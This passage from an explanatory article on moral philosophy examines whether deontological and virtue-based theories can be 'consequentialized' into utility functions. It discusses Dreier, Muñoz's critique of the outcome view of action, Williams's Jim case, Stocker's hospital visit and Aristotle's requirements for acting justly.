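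The no-lying theory has a similar structure, though its formula obscures this. If we read the scores as amounts of a single good, lying to save five people is worse than staying silent, by one-sixth of the value of honestly saving one person. Someone can accept the theory without believing this. A pair of numbers, one for honesty and one for people saved, keeps the two considerations separate. A consequentialist who uses the pair and calls both entries "good" might well differ from the deontologist only in wording, as in Dreier's example about equality.

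The comparison with temperature suggests a stricter test, which is whether the conversion can be reversed without losing information. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and back. We can also go from a theory's reasons to its verdicts, and from its verdicts to 1/0 scores, but we cannot recover the reasons from the scores, because theories based on rights, oaths or God's will can all produce the same scores. So the 1/0 function is a notation for a theory's verdicts, not for the whole theory. Dreier could reply that a moral theory consists only of its verdicts, but Andrew Schroeder notes that this is a very strong claim that would need extensive argument, and Dreier himself calls his view a "hunch".

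A further problem is that a utility function gives definite verdicts about what ought to be done only together with a rule about what counts as an option. In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if you raise both arms, and dreadful things will happen if you raise only your left. Raising only your right arm, or neither, has acceptable results. You could raise both, but you know that if you raise your left arm, you won't in fact raise your right. Should you raise your left arm? If the answer depends on what would actually happen, you should not, because the result would be dreadful. If it depends on the best thing you could do that includes raising your left arm, you should, because you could raise both. Two people can therefore accept the same ranking of outcomes and still disagree about what you ought to do.

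### Whether consequentializing undermines its own appeal

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that the intuitive argument is self-defeating. He starts with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Consequentializers can say that pushing him is wrong because killing is bad in itself. But Muñoz argues that this claim conflicts with the view of action that made consequentialism attractive.

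On that view, to act is just to produce an outcome, so only outcomes could count for or against an act. Muñoz contrasts reasons about what an act will bring about with "responsive" reasons, which come from the existing situation, such as a promise you have made or a right someone has. If responsive reasons exist, the best outcome may not settle what to do. He compares action with belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money may be a reason to get yourself hypnotised, but not a reason to think the sum is correct. Most people don't feel compelled to say that we may believe whatever has the best results, because belief is supposed to respond to the facts. If acts can also be responses, there is less reason to say that we may do whatever has the best results.

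Muñoz then argues that consequentializers cannot keep the view that acting is only producing an outcome. He imagines a villain who can make people disappear by willing it, without moving. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and the villain saves them by making a sixth disappear. In another, all six are about to disappear, and the villain can save either the five or the one, so he saves the five. One person disappears in both cases, so the later effects are the same, but the villain kills someone only in the first. If acting is only producing an outcome, nothing about the two acts could make one worse than the other.

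A consequentializer might reply that one act produces a killing and the other a letting-die. Muñoz answers that the acts must differ in some other way before this can be true. The obvious difference is that the sixth person was already in danger in the second case, which is a fact about the situation and not about what the villain brings about. Using that fact to distinguish the acts would mean accepting a responsive reason.

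This is a serious problem for anyone who became a consequentialist because of that view of action. It doesn't affect Dreier's argument or the pragmatic one, as Muñoz acknowledges, and a utility function can still give the villain's two acts different scores, as long as their descriptions mention who was already in danger. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Constraints*, still argues that constraints fit better into an agent-relative consequentialism than into the standard theory of side-constraints. The dispute about action also continues. According to *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), Hurley takes consequentialism to be unacceptable from the start and tries to explain away its abstract appeal, partly by examining its links with theories of action.

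### Integrity, motive and character

Some critics object to the maximising agent as a moral ideal. In 1973 Bernard Williams described Jim, a traveller who comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot. Williams was troubled by how obvious utilitarians must find this answer. He also thought that asking Jim to treat his own deepest commitments as one more item to add to the total was an attack on his integrity.

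If the objection is that Jim should refuse, a utility function can represent that verdict. Suppose the function deducts 1 point for every captive the soldiers shoot and 25 for any captive he shoots himself. Refusing scores −20 and shooting scores −25, so he should refuse. If Williams's point is only that Jim may refuse, then, as with the choice between medicine and music, a tie would not be enough, because one more captive would break it.

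Representing the verdict doesn't answer the part of the objection that is about explanation. Consequentializers can justify the penalty of 25 by saying that Jim has a special responsibility for his own actions, an idea Williams defended. But Jim's commitments would still matter only through their effect on a ranking, and Williams could object to that too. The worry that Jim would have to calculate is easier to answer, because the ranking can be a criterion of rightness without being a decision procedure. Jim can refuse simply because he won't kill.

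Michael Stocker's 1976 objection is about motives. You are bored in hospital, and a friend comes to visit. You are delighted until you realise that he came only because he thought it was his duty. The visit was the right thing to do, so a utility function can represent the verdict, but something is wrong with the way your friend decided. The usual reply is again that a criterion of rightness doesn't have to be a motive. The visit might be right because it ranks highest, while your friend comes because he likes you. Stocker thought that people would lead divided lives if their motives differed from the reasons their theory gives them. If that is a defect, it affects theories of duty as well as maximising theories. Stocker aimed his argument at both, and someone who tells you the truth only because a rule requires it can seem just as cold.

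Some forms of virtue ethics evaluate only people's characters, not their acts. A utility function could still represent them by ranking characters, provided that any two can be compared. McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, notes that consequentialists can evaluate motives and character traits as well as acts. Julia Driver, for example, holds that traits are valuable because they tend to have good consequences. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* reports that Peterson takes this as evidence that virtue ethics and consequentialism are not fundamentally different. But it also cites Chappell's view that virtue ethicists, unlike consequentialists, accept some reasons that don't come from the future. If so, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist could both rank generosity above meanness, but for different reasons.

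Other virtue ethicists do evaluate acts, but they also consider the agent's knowledge, motive and character. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* quotes Aristotle's three requirements for acting justly. The agent must know that the act is virtuous, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a firm and unchanging state of character. Someone who pays for coffee only because paying has the highest score fails the second requirement. A utility function that represents Aristotle's standard must therefore give "pay for its own sake" a higher number than "pay because it has the highest score". Such a function is consistent, but anyone who used it as a decision procedure would be paying because of the score, and so would not take the option it ranks highest.
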